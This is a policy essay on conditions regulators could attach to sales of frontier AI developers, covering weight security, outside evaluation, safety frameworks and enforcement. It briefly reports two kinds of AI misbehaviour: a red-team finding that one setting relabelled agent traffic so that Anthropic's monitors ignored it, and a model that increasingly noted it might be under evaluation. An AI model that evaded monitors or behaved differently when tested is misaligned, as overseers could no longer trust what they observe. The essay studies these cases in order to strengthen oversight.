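Before clearance, the reviewer needs an inventory of every copy of the weights, because a thief needs only the least protected one. The inventory should include backups, versions saved during training, fine-tuned variants and copies on other companies' machines. The developer may not have a complete list. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops.

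The reviewer also needs a list of every person, software account and AI agent that can access the weights. Experts disagree about how short this list should be. The research organisation RAND interviewed 32 of them for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impractical. A reviewer would do better to ask for a reason for each entry than to impose a limit.

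A condition can set the standard of protection using the five security levels that RAND proposed in the same report. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | All copies on a few monitored systems; outside security reviews |
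| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal staff | Access only through software that hinders copying; several people approve sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage with no outside network connection; supervised access for everyone |

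SL3 seems the right minimum for a sale. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, and a takeover creates new ones, because the buyer's engineers arrive just as some of the seller's staff learn they may lose their jobs. If the buyer has ties to a foreign state, SL4 is closer to the threat.

A reviewer could not sensibly demand SL5 at closing, because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of an industry task force, has since set out draft requirements. The draft requires developers to keep model weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, and to have two people authorise critical operations. It concentrates on the buildings, chips and staff vetting that developers must plan years ahead to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A condition could forbid the buyer from cancelling any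 of these preparations that the seller had already begun.

RAND says its security levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so an order that said only "meet SL3" would invite argument about what it requires. The order should list the measures and name the person who decides whether a substitute is good enough.

The buyer will want to examine the model before closing and can do so without receiving a copy. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean rooms", isolated environments where a few approved people study sensitive material and take nothing away. The buyer's engineers could query the model there, on the seller's machines.

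After closing, the weights should stay on a separate system until an independent assessor confirms that the buyer's own system meets the standard. A hardware limit on outgoing data would help during this period. At one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, compared with 13 minutes over a fast connection. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too, with some considering it extremely useful and inexpensive and others considering it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

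The buyer could prove compliance with access logs and reports from specialists who have tried to steal the weights. A certificate that someone has deleted a copy is weaker evidence, because nobody can rule out other copies. A new site, a new hosting company, a suspected theft or a plan to publish the weights should reopen the review.

The custody duty could end once anyone can lawfully download an equally capable model, since theft would then add little danger. The US export control on model weights, adopted in January 2025 and since repealed, had a similar cut-off. A fixed end date would be simpler, but it might arrive while the model was still dangerous.

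### Evaluation

A duty to test "the model" becomes unclear as soon as the buyer changes the model. Suppose the buyer fine-tunes it in January, connects it to new tools in March, and in June trains a successor on the seller's data using its own methods. The condition should cover the version sold, anything trained from its weights, anything trained largely on its outputs, and any model whose training combines the two companies' data or methods. It should also cover models the buyer uses only internally, since unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

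The conditions should require new tests after further training above a stated amount, the removal of a safeguard, the addition of a significant new tool or permission, or a merger of the training pipelines. The amount of training compute is a poor trigger on its own because a little fine-tuning can undo a safeguard.

The condition should name the dangers to test for, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the decision each result must inform. Evaluators need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, or they may measure only how well the safeguards work. They should also run the seller's tests on the seller's model before the deal closes, so that they have a baseline for later results.

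An outside evaluator should run or repeat the most important tests. The buyer can pay, but the authority should approve the evaluator, and the fee must not depend on the result. How much the evaluator can conclude depends on access and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that it calls very uncertain.

| Audit level | Time | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
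|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods unknown to the designers |

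A limited audit relies mostly on questioning the model through an interface and on what the company tells the auditors. In a moderate audit, the auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

Evaluators have also begun working inside developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give outsiders access to systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. In March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitors ignored it. METR thought this flaw would have been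 very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

That finding matters for mergers because joining two companies' systems creates many places where one system may mislabel what the other sends. A test finished before the merger closes would miss faults that appear only when engineers connect the systems.

The second visit shows how hard it is to set a timetable in advance. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack but needed six. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. They still couldn't query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly.

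A limited audit might just fit into the first stage of a review, which lasts roughly 30 to 45 days in the American, British and EU systems. But vetting, confidentiality agreements and system access could take up much of that time. A moderate audit would need an in-depth investigation, which many deals never reach. The two stages together last 90 days at CFIUS and 115 working days at the European Commission.

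The companies could avoid much of this problem by commissioning a limited audit before they file. The authority could then require a moderate one within, say, six months of closing. Because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, the auditor should also report at closing on anything that has changed.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators. A developer that already hosts them has an advantage, because the evaluators know its systems and have contracts in place. For such a developer, the most useful condition may be that the buyer maintains the evaluators' access throughout integration. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. They would let the developer redact sensitive information but not embarrassing findings. Those reports would be good proof of compliance.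 Serious incidents should prompt an extra investigation.

The evaluation duty could end after a stated number of major releases, or once a law requires equivalent tests. Until then, the authority should be able to replace an evaluator that loses its independence or lacks the necessary skills.

### Safety commitments

Frameworks change so often that a condition must name a version. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, dated May 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, dated September, and an xAI framework dated 20 August. xAI had another version by 30 December and a third by the following June. An order to follow "xAI's framework" could have referred to three different versions within 11 months.

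The authority also has to choose carefully which date's version of the framework to adopt. If it adopts the version in force at closing, the seller can weaken the framework beforehand to make the company easier to sell. The order could instead use the version in force when negotiations began, plus any later improvements.

Before clearance, the companies should supply that text, the internal procedures that put it into practice, and records of recent borderline decisions. An auditor can later compare the buyer's decisions with those records. For example, if the seller once delayed a release because two testers disagreed, the auditor can ask what the buyer did in a similar case.

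The buyer would have to adopt the named version of the framework and, before weakening it, give the authority written reasons and perhaps 30 days' notice. The order should define weakening to include raising a danger threshold, dropping a test, exempting internal models or turning "must" into "may". The buyer could strengthen the framework at any time without notice. California already makes large developers publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, so the condition would mainly add a warning while there was still time to object.

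A buyer may also have its own framework, with different limits from the target's for the same danger. Until the companies write a joint framework, the stricter rule on each point should apply. The sample framework from METR (2025), which has sections on what should prompt a reassessment, what the reassessment should contain, and a log of changes, would help with drafting.

To check compliance, an auditor would compare the framework with release checklists, records of staff concerns, and interviews. This calls for at least a moderate audit, because a limited one can't reliably detect a gap between policy and practice. The review should reopen if the company proposes weakening the framework, dismisses the person responsible for it, or has a serious incident. The duty could end when an auditor finds that the joint framework is at least as protective as the old one.

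### An invented sale

Marram, its buyers and the details of the sales below are invented. Marram is an American developer with one frontier model, which it trained with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations and sells through an online service. Its British subsidiary runs most of its safety tests, and its French subsidiary researches training methods. In its framework, Marram promises to test before every release whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to protect the weights with SL3 security. The sale takes place in late 2028, when the EU's screening law applies.

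The inventory shows six copies of the weights. Three are in American data centres, one is in London and one is in Paris. The sixth is on the workstation of a Seattle engineer who had forgotten about it. Marram deletes that copy before filing.

The table shows which terms each authority could insist on if the buyer objected. It assumes the buyer is a rival developer in the two merger columns and a foreign state fund in the other three. A buyer that badly wants to close the deal might accept more terms.

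| Condition | US merger review | EU merger control | CFIUS | EU screening law | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, access list and SL3 security | Arguable: if the companies compete on security | Arguable: same reason | Clearly allowed: buyer's access creates the risk | Clearly allowed: same reason | Clearly allowed: same reason |
| No copy for the buyer before closing | Arguable: law bars early control, perhaps not every copy | Arguable: same reason | Clearly allowed: prevents early access | Clearly allowed: prevents early access | Clearly allowed: interim order |
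| Separate systems after closing | Arguable: must cure a competition problem | Arguable: resembles Google's Fitbit promise | Clearly allowed: resembles existing agreements | Clearly allowed: law lists access limits | Clearly allowed: limits the buyer's access |
| Tests for hidden sabotage | Not allowed: no harm to competition | Not allowed: same reason | Clearly allowed: new owner could plant it | Arguable: must add to AI Act tests | Clearly allowed: new owner could plant it |
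| Tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Not allowed: danger is not lost competition | Not allowed: same reason | Arguable: danger predates the sale | Arguable: AI Act already requires tests | Arguable: sale must add to the danger |
| Adoption of the whole framework | Not allowed: far wider than competition | Not allowed: same reason | Not allowed: covers risks unrelated to the buyer | Not allowed: same reason | Arguable: may be disproportionate |
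| Notice before weakening its security terms | Arguable: only to support a security remedy | Arguable: same reason | Clearly allowed: supports the custody terms | Clearly allowed: same reason | Clearly allowed: resembles existing notice duties |

Suppose first that the buyer is a large American technology company with its own frontier model. It plans to combine the two training pipelines within six months and close Marram's testing team. American and European merger authorities and British ministers can review the deal, but CFIUS cannot. France can probably review it too, because a new foreign owner would control the Paris laboratory.

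The American agencies could ask for security terms if sales records showed that security affected which of the two companies customers chose. France could restrict access to the Paris copy. A British order could in principle cover every copy, since the buyer does business in the UK, but ministers would first have to find that an American technology company's purchase created a national security risk. The three copies in American data centres might therefore have the weakest protection. No authority could clearly require tests for dangerous capabilities after the pipelines merge, although Marram's existing duties under state law and the EU AI Act would continue.

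If a foreign state fund buys all of Marram instead, the terms can be much stronger. The fund must file with CFIUS, because it is buying more than a quarter of the votes and Marram holds sensitive data about its American users. It also needs approval in London and Paris. The fund has no engineers and no need to access the weights, so the orders can keep its employees off the access list and technical details out of its directors' papers. The orders can also require SL3 at closing and SL4 within two years, and CFIUS can require sabotage tests before any federal agency gets a new version.

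Three authorities might describe the same security measures differently. They could avoid this by attaching the same technical annex, with one inventory and one assessor, to all three orders. The companies would have to consent to the authorities sharing confidential details.

The fund has no rival team to merge with Marram's and may well leave Marram's managers alone, so its plans would change Marram's safety work much less than the technology company's would. The fund would still face far more conditions, because review under the laws depends first on who the buyer is and then on what it intends to do.

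Now suppose an American chipmaker takes a non-exclusive licence to the weights and hires 40 of Marram's researchers, including most of its testers. Marram keeps its own copies, its customers and its legal duties. The chipmaker probably doesn't have to make a merger filing in the United States or the EU. CFIUS can't act because the chipmaker is American, and the EU's screening law doesn't apply because the chipmaker gains no say in running the French subsidiary.

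Only British ministers clearly have the power to examine the licence, because the model serves customers in the UK. Nobody would have to tell them about it, and they seldom call in deals for assets alone. If they called this one in and found a security risk, they could regulate how the chipmaker kept its copy in Texas, because it has an office in London. They could require SL3 and forbid the chipmaker to pass the weights on.

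Those terms would not cover what the researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that valuable techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can pass on some of them in a brief conversation. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. An order could require the chipmaker to divide up knowledge of Marram's training methods in this way, but the researchers would still remember what they already know.

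Marram's more immediate problem is that it has lost its testers. An order could require the chipmaker to lend them back until Marram had hired replacements and an evaluator had confirmed the replacements could do the work. Without an order, Marram could write the same term into the licence, but it would have to enforce the term itself against the company whose payments it might depend on.

### Outdated tests and weak frameworks

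A critic could object that any test written into an order will soon be outdated, especially because AI models can learn to recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and more than 20% later. A test that a buyer has known about for three years may reveal little about the buyer or the model.

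The order can avoid this by specifying the danger and the quality of evidence required, and letting the evaluator choose the test. To replace a test, the evaluator would give written reasons and run the old and new tests side by side once so that the results remained comparable. But a buyer can dispute whether a test was good enough more easily than whether it ran a named test, so the order needs a quick way to settle disagreements. The flexibility still seems worthwhile for evaluations. Custody terms can stay more rigid, since an inventory of copies doesn't go out of date in the same way.

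The other objection is that a condition may lock in a bad framework. An order to preserve xAI's December 2025 text, for example, would have kept its very loose limit on dishonesty. Allowing the buyer to make improvements without permission solves part of this problem, because the old text is then only a minimum. Requiring advance notice of changes instead of consent also lets the buyer replace a clumsy rule with a better one that looks weaker on paper.

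But a minimum can be too low, and the buyer could cite the order as official approval of it. The authority usually couldn't raise the standard, because the sale didn't cause the weakness. An auditor can at least compare the framework with good practice elsewhere, as well as with the company's own promises, and publish the differences. If the framework contains almost no commitments, the authority should leave it out of the order and settle for securing the weights.

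## Whether conditions hold after the deal closes

Once a deal closes, the authority can no longer refuse clearance, and delay no longer hurts the buyer. The authority can still inspect, fine and sue, and occasionally it can force a sale. Those powers have a mixed record in ordinary mergers. With frontier AI, the authority could use them to restart a testing programme that a buyer had neglected, but not to take back model weights that someone had copied.

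### The powers that remain

An authority has to find out that a buyer has broken a condition before it can act. The cheapest method is to make the buyer report its own breaches, but this mostly catches those the buyer has noticed and is willing to admit. A monitoring trustee, like the one for Google's Fitbit promises, is an outside person or firm that the merged company pays but that answers to the authority. CFIUS also uses outside monitors, who follow a company continuously, and auditors, who check it at intervals. Section 721 requires CFIUS to make sure that an outside monitor owes no duty of loyalty to the companies.

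If the authority finds a breach, it can usually seek a fine. British ministers can fine a company up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. In late 2024, CFIUS raised its maximum fine to $5 million per violation or the value of the deal, whichever is higher. Courts can order a company to comply and punish it for contempt if it refuses. In some circumstances, CFIUS can also reopen a clearance, agree with the company on a plan to fix the breach, or require it to file all its reviewable deals for up to five years.

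The last resort is to undo the deal. The European Commission can order companies to dissolve a merger if they break a condition of its clearance. But according to a 2022 discussion at the OECD, few countries have the power to undo completed mergers that harm competition, and those that do rarely use it.

### How well merger remedies have worked

Most of the evidence concerns divestitures, in which the merging companies sell part of the business to preserve competition. The FTC (2017) reviewed its orders from 2006 to 2012 and judged its process generally effective. It used case studies for most industries and counted a remedy as a success if competition stayed at its earlier level or returned to it within two to three years. By that measure, 69% of these remedies succeeded, and another 14% were "qualified successes" because competition took longer to recover.

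Newer studies that follow the sold assets are less encouraging. *Antitrust on Aisle Five* (Dong, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compares 448 American supermarkets that merging chains sold under FTC orders with ten similar nearby stores each. Employment at the sold stores fell by 31% on average over five years, counting those that closed. The merging chains usually propose which stores to sell and to whom, and they tended to offer weaker stores, often to less capable buyers. A company that proposes its own safety monitor has a similar incentive to choose a weak one.

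Whether a merger condition appears to have worked can depend on what is measured. In its reviews, the FTC counted the sale of an experimental drug as a success if the transfer took place. *Pharmaceutical Mergers* (Feldman, Schor and colleagues, 2026) followed 75 such drugs after the transfer and found that 81% never reached 1% of their market. Many experimental drugs fail whoever owns them, so the sales didn't necessarily cause those failures. Still, an authority that checked only whether a buyer had filed its evaluation reports would repeat the FTC's mistake.

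Safety conditions would mostly govern conduct, and the evidence on conduct remedies is thinner. The economist John Kwoka collected about 50 studies of past mergers, with some 120 estimates of price changes. An effective remedy should prevent any price rise, but *Merger Remedies* (Kwoka, 2016) reported average rises of 7.1% after mergers with divestitures and 16.0% after mergers with conduct remedies.

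Those averages are weak evidence. Vita, an FTC economist, pointed out in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2018) that they rested on six divestiture cases and four conduct cases, and that Kwoka had since conceded that three of the ten didn't belong. Kwoka also gave no standard errors, so we can't tell whether the gap between the two figures is due to chance. Agencies may also reserve conduct remedies for mergers that are harder to fix.

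Kwoka's explanation is more useful than his averages. A divestiture gives the assets to an owner who profits from competing with them, whereas a conduct remedy requires a company to act against its own interests, so the company will look for ways around it. He expects conduct remedies to work better when the products are simple, the units are physically separate, outsiders monitor them and the technology changes slowly. Weight custody meets the conditions of physical separation and outside monitoring if the order is well designed. An evaluation duty on a frontier developer fails two of the conditions, because the products are complex and the technology changes quickly.

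*Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* supports this, although it concerns remedies for anticompetitive behaviour, not mergers. It covered 108 decisions from 2003 to 2022 and examined twelve cases in depth, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix*. Fewer than half the remedies were effective (Simmons & Simmons' *EC study advocates for faster and more efficient EU antitrust remedies* (2025)). Purely behavioural remedies did worst, and the study recommends using monitoring trustees more often.

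Authorities have drawn different conclusions from this record. *Behavioral remedies remain out of fashion at EU merger watchdog* (Boyce, 2025) found that all nine deals the European Commission cleared with commitments in 2025 involved selling assets. But the UK's CMA has become more willing to accept promises about conduct. Skadden's *Beyond Divestitures* (2026) gives the example of Vodafone and Three, mobile networks that merged after promising to invest in their network, cap some tariffs and give other operators wholesale access.

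### What CFIUS has punished

CFIUS imposed its largest penalty, $60 million, on T-Mobile in a case that resembles a failure to keep model weights secure. T-Mobile, which is majority-owned by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a national security agreement in 2018 so that it could merge with Sprint. CFIUS determined that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company failed to take appropriate measures against unauthorised access to certain sensitive data and failed to report some incidents promptly. It concluded that these violations harmed national security.

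T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was integrating Sprint's systems. According to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024), it said the problems affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, that the data never left the law enforcement community, and that it had reported the matter promptly. If T-Mobile's account is right, nobody broke the agreement on purpose. A developer's weights would also be most exposed while two companies were joining their networks.

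The penalty became public in August 2024, about three years after the last violation. T-Mobile's revenue the year before was about $79 billion, so the fine equalled less than seven hours of sales. The publicity may have hurt the company more than the fine, since CFIUS seldom names the companies it penalises.

Two other penalties from 2024 show how a safety condition might fail. In one, the companies didn't ensure that certain sensitive assets went to a protected subsidiary when the deal closed, as the foreign buyer's agreement required. The buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary, and the companies agreed to pay $18 million, part of which CFIUS could waive. In the other, a company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders organised the removal of all its independent directors. This left the company without a security director and the board's security committee unable to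 function. Owners can evidently remove the people who check compliance with a rule without changing the rule, so an order that relies on a safety committee should specify what happens when its seats are empty.

CFIUS has sometimes sent a letter instead of imposing a fine, as it did when companies failed to keep protected information on a separate network or to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. It generally reserves such letters for first-time, inadvertent breaches with little potential for harm, and a leak of frontier weights would be hard to describe that way.

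CFIUS lists nine penalties from 2018 to 2024, and all but one concern broken agreements or orders. The list can't show how often companies comply, because it leaves out any breaches CFIUS never found. None of the nine involved a duty to test a product.

### Nvidia's promises to China

The chipmaker Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, for about $7 billion in 2020. China's merger authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, approved the deal with conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying its AI chips and Mellanox's equipment to Chinese customers on fair terms, not force customers to buy the two together, and keep its products compatible with competitors' products.

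From 2022, the United States barred Nvidia from selling its most powerful chips to China. The Chinese authority opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after Washington had tightened its chip controls again. In September 2025, during trade talks between the two governments in Madrid, the authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the antimonopoly law and the conditions, but did not say which conditions. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects.

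If the finding concerns supply, one government may be punishing Nvidia for obeying another. Safety conditions could create the same conflict. For example, a British order might require a buyer to let British officials test its unreleased models, and a later American export rule might forbid that access. The order should therefore specify how the buyer must report such a conflict and what it must offer instead.

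The timing also suggests that a government can leave a long-running condition unenforced until it wants something else. That would be harder if an outside assessor checked compliance against a clear test on fixed dates.

### What an order can't undo

When a company breaks a promise to supply a competitor, a court can make it start supplying again, but an order to delete copied weights can't rule out other copies. The FTC has ordered companies to destroy models before. In 2021, it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures and confirm in writing that it had. An order like this is enough to stop an honest company from selling a product, but it would be much less reassuring for a model that a foreign intelligence service wanted.

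A forced sale has the same weakness. The developer would get a new owner, but the old one might still have the weights, or a successor model trained on their outputs. The sale might also come too late to save the developer. Kwoka and Valletti (2026), in *Confronting Consummated Mergers*, examined all 48 American enforcement actions against completed mergers from 2001 to 2023. In 44% of them, the assets the companies had to sell were no longer in the market two to four years later. The assets survived more often when the agency acted quickly and when an independent third party bought them. An AI laboratory would probably be more fragile than most businesses, because much of its value is in staff who can leave during a legal dispute over the sale.

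Models also change faster than authorities can enforce conditions. If a penalty arrived three years late, as T-Mobile's did, the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The authority would do better to ask for quick remedies, such as suspending the buyer's access to the weights within days of a suspected breach.

Outsiders may never see a breach of an evaluation duty. A buyer could run every required test with less skilled testers and less computing time, and report truthfully that the model had failed to help with a biological weapon. To outsiders, that result would look the same as one from a good test of a safe model. The order could make the buyer keep a copy of each released model so that an evaluator could repeat a few tests without warning, but those copies would need guarding too.

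Larger fines are a poor substitute for that kind of checking. Suppose a buyer saves $5 million a year by testing carelessly, and the authority would catch it in one year out of ten. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to make carelessness unprofitable. If surprise tests raised the chance of detection to one in two, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough.

When a condition covers custody of the model weights, keeping them on a separate system until an assessor approves the buyer's security would also preserve some of the authority's leverage. The buyer would still have a reason to act quickly, as it did before clearance.

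### Meta's purchase of Manus

China's effort to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus is the clearest attempt so far to undo a completed AI deal. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding. Its founders started it in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion. Some accounts describe the purchase as only proposed, but O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) says that it closed that month and that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations.

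On 27 April 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from it. Its statement was one line long and didn't name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). It also gave no reasons. The decision came from the office that runs China's security review of foreign investment, so it was almost certainly based on the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. O'Melveny calls this the first time China has used them to unwind a completed deal.

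Those measures gave officials the powers they needed. They cover indirect investments, and *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that after prohibiting a deal, the authorities may make the parties sell shares or assets, or return things to how they were before the deal. China's export controls and data rules apply to technology and information, but can't reverse a change of ownership. A merger case would have required officials to have evidence of harm to competition and to publish their reasons.

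Meta complied in stages. By 12 June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since 29 December, the date of the acquisition, citing unspecified regulatory requirements (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By early September the founders were running Manus independently again (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026). In October, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) described Manus as back in the Chinese market.

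The unwinding therefore worked for ownership and operations, and it took a little over four months. It is much less clear whether it undid Meta's access to Manus's technology, because Meta had owned Manus for almost four months before the order. Zhou writes that Manus's main value reportedly lay in its algorithms, system design and method of coordinating several models. Cutting a data link stops further copying, but it doesn't show whether Meta kept code or design documents, and Meta's engineers still know whatever they learned. If Manus had owned a frontier model, four months would have been ample time to copy the weights.

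Zhou infers that the agency was concerned about losing strategic technology, data and talent to an American company, though the agency gave no explanation. The order wasn't about safety, but it shows that a determined government can reverse a deal between companies based abroad, at least when the business has strong ties to that government's country. A safety authority without similar leverage over the founders and the technology might find the buyer less willing to comply.

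### Who should do the monitoring

No existing body has the expertise, the access and the independence to police all the conditions in a frontier AI deal.

| Monitor | Expertise | Access | Independence | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition agency | Markets and company documents; little on AI models | Strong, under its own orders | Separate from the buyer, but open to political pressure | A technical trustee |
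| Security agency | Spying, theft and access control | Strong, under its own conditions | Separate from the buyer, but may want to use the model | Specialists in model testing |
| AI safety institute | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Mostly voluntary | A public body that relies on developers' goodwill | A legal right to inspect and test |
| Private auditor | Varies; the best rival the institutes | Whatever its contract allows | Weak if the buyer chooses and pays it | Appointment by the authority, and a right to report to it |

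A security agency is well suited to monitoring custody conditions, with private specialists testing the buyer's defences by attacking them and checking its logs. Evaluation duties are better suited to a private evaluator, appointed by the authority and supervised by an AI safety institute. The institute could repeat a sample of the tests, which would help to catch an evaluator that had become too close to the company. A competition agency should monitor safety only when its own remedy depends on safety, and even then it can get help from experts elsewhere. In the Vodafone and Three merger, the CMA arranged for the telecoms regulator Ofcom to help oversee the network investment.

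One authority still has to be responsible for acting on what the monitors find. Otherwise an evaluator might report a failed test to an institute that has no power to order anything, while the agency that could go to court never hears about it.

The law on sharing information varies. CFIUS can pass confidential material to allied governments or other parts of the US government, such as the Commerce Department's AI centre, when national security requires it. British ministers can share what they collect under the National Security and Investment Act with another public authority to help them carry out their functions or to protect national security, so the AI Security Institute could see it.

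Merger authorities have less freedom to share information. American ones would probably need the companies' consent. Under the EU Merger Regulation, officials may use information only for the purpose they collected it for, so the Commission's merger staff couldn't simply give a developer's documents to their colleagues who enforce the AI Act. A buyer has little reason to sign a waiver after closing, so a safety condition should name every body that may receive the monitor's reports, as Google's Fitbit commitments did.

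## Safety licences that need consent to transfer, and proposals for AI

An authority that negotiates conditions for a single sale loses most of its power when the deal closes. It keeps that power in some industries, where a company needs a licence to operate and a new owner cannot take over the licence without official consent. American law requires this consent for nuclear reactors and broadcasting stations, and bankruptcy law has a narrower procedure that protects customers' data when a company fails. Each could be adapted for frontier AI, though only the nuclear rule comes with detailed safety duties that the new owner inherits.

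### Nuclear reactors

Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act prohibits the direct or indirect transfer of a reactor licence without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.80, applies this to changes in who controls the licence holder, so a company needs consent to buy the operator's parent as well as to buy the reactor.

The buyer must supply the same information about its technical and financial qualifications as an applicant for a new licence. NRC staff check whether the buyer will have competent managers and operators, whether it can pay to run the plant and eventually dismantle it, and whether the buyer would be under foreign control. They do not reconsider the reactor's design, because the licence's safety conditions carry over to the new holder. Anyone the transfer would affect has 20 days after the public notice to ask for a hearing.

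The check applies even to transfers between subsidiaries of the same company, as at the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan. Holtec, which dismantles reactors, bought the plant in 2022 just after it shut down, and later decided to restart it. The Holtec subsidiary in charge of the site had qualified only to dismantle it, so Holtec asked the NRC to let it transfer the operating authority to another subsidiary, Palisades Energy. The NRC consented in July 2025, along with other approvals for the restart. Because Holtec was the ultimate owner throughout, an exemption for companies under common control, like the one SpaceX may have used when it bought xAI, would have removed the check.

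The NRC can consent to a transfer fairly quickly. When the power company Vistra bought Energy Harbor, which owned four reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania, the NRC consented in September 2023, about six months after the companies announced the deal. The companies then waited for approval from the federal energy regulator and closed the deal in March 2024.

Nuclear licence transfers are manageable largely because the licence specifies what the operator must do, so the NRC only has to decide whether the new operator can do it. California and New York let developers write most of their own safety frameworks, so an official who approved a transfer would often be approving the buyer's promise to follow a framework the buyer could rewrite. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes borrowing other parts of nuclear regulation, including official hazard levels, required safeguards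 for each level, and independent examiners inside the companies. These would give a transfer rule firmer requirements to preserve.

Unlike a nuclear reactor, an AI model's weights can be copied, so a consent rule for AI would have to cover each new holder of the weights as well as each new owner of the company.

### Broadcasting stations

The Communications Act sets a much broader test. Before a broadcasting licence is transferred, the companies must satisfy the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that the transfer serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". The burden of proof is on the companies, whereas in an ordinary merger case the government has to prove harm to competition. The FCC can weigh national security, local service and the range of viewpoints on air as well as competition. If it cannot find that the transfer serves the public, it must send the application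 to a hearing, which can take long enough for the deal to collapse.

An AI regulator with a test like that could require a buyer to secure the weights, keep testing and follow the seller's whole safety framework. It would not have to connect these requirements to lost competition or foreign ownership. But it could also impose many conditions unrelated to safety, as the FCC's review of Skydance and Paramount suggests.

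Skydance, a film company, agreed in 2024 to an $8 billion merger with Paramount, the owner of CBS and 28 local television stations. In early July 2025, while the FCC was still deciding whether to approve the merger, Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit in which President Trump accused CBS of deceptively editing an interview with Kamala Harris. About three weeks later, the FCC approved the merger by two votes to one. Skydance had promised that CBS would reflect a range of viewpoints, that an ombudsman would review complaints of bias for at least two years, and that the company would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes.

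The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, said the lawsuit played no part in the review. The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, objected that the agency was imposing controls on newsroom decisions. Whatever the motive, the government obtained promises about journalism from a company that needed its approval, although the same Act forbids the FCC from censoring broadcasts.

The temptation would be at least as strong with a chatbot that answers political questions for hundreds of millions of people. A regulator told to protect the public interest could ask a buyer to change those answers and call it a safety condition. WilmerHale already expects lawmakers to ask developers about bias testing, and describes a growing focus in Congress on the output of leading models.

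### When a developer goes bankrupt

In a bankruptcy, a court supervises the sale, and the people running the company must try to raise as much as they can for its creditors. American courts can approve a sale of assets free of many claims against the seller, which makes it harder to hold the buyer to the seller's obligations. The sale can also move quickly, because the usual waiting period for merger review falls from 30 days to 15.

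Congress made an exception for personal data. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing on customers' information, a court generally cannot approve a sale that departs from the policy until it appoints an independent ombudsman. The ombudsman can advise the judge on what customers might lose and how to reduce the harm.

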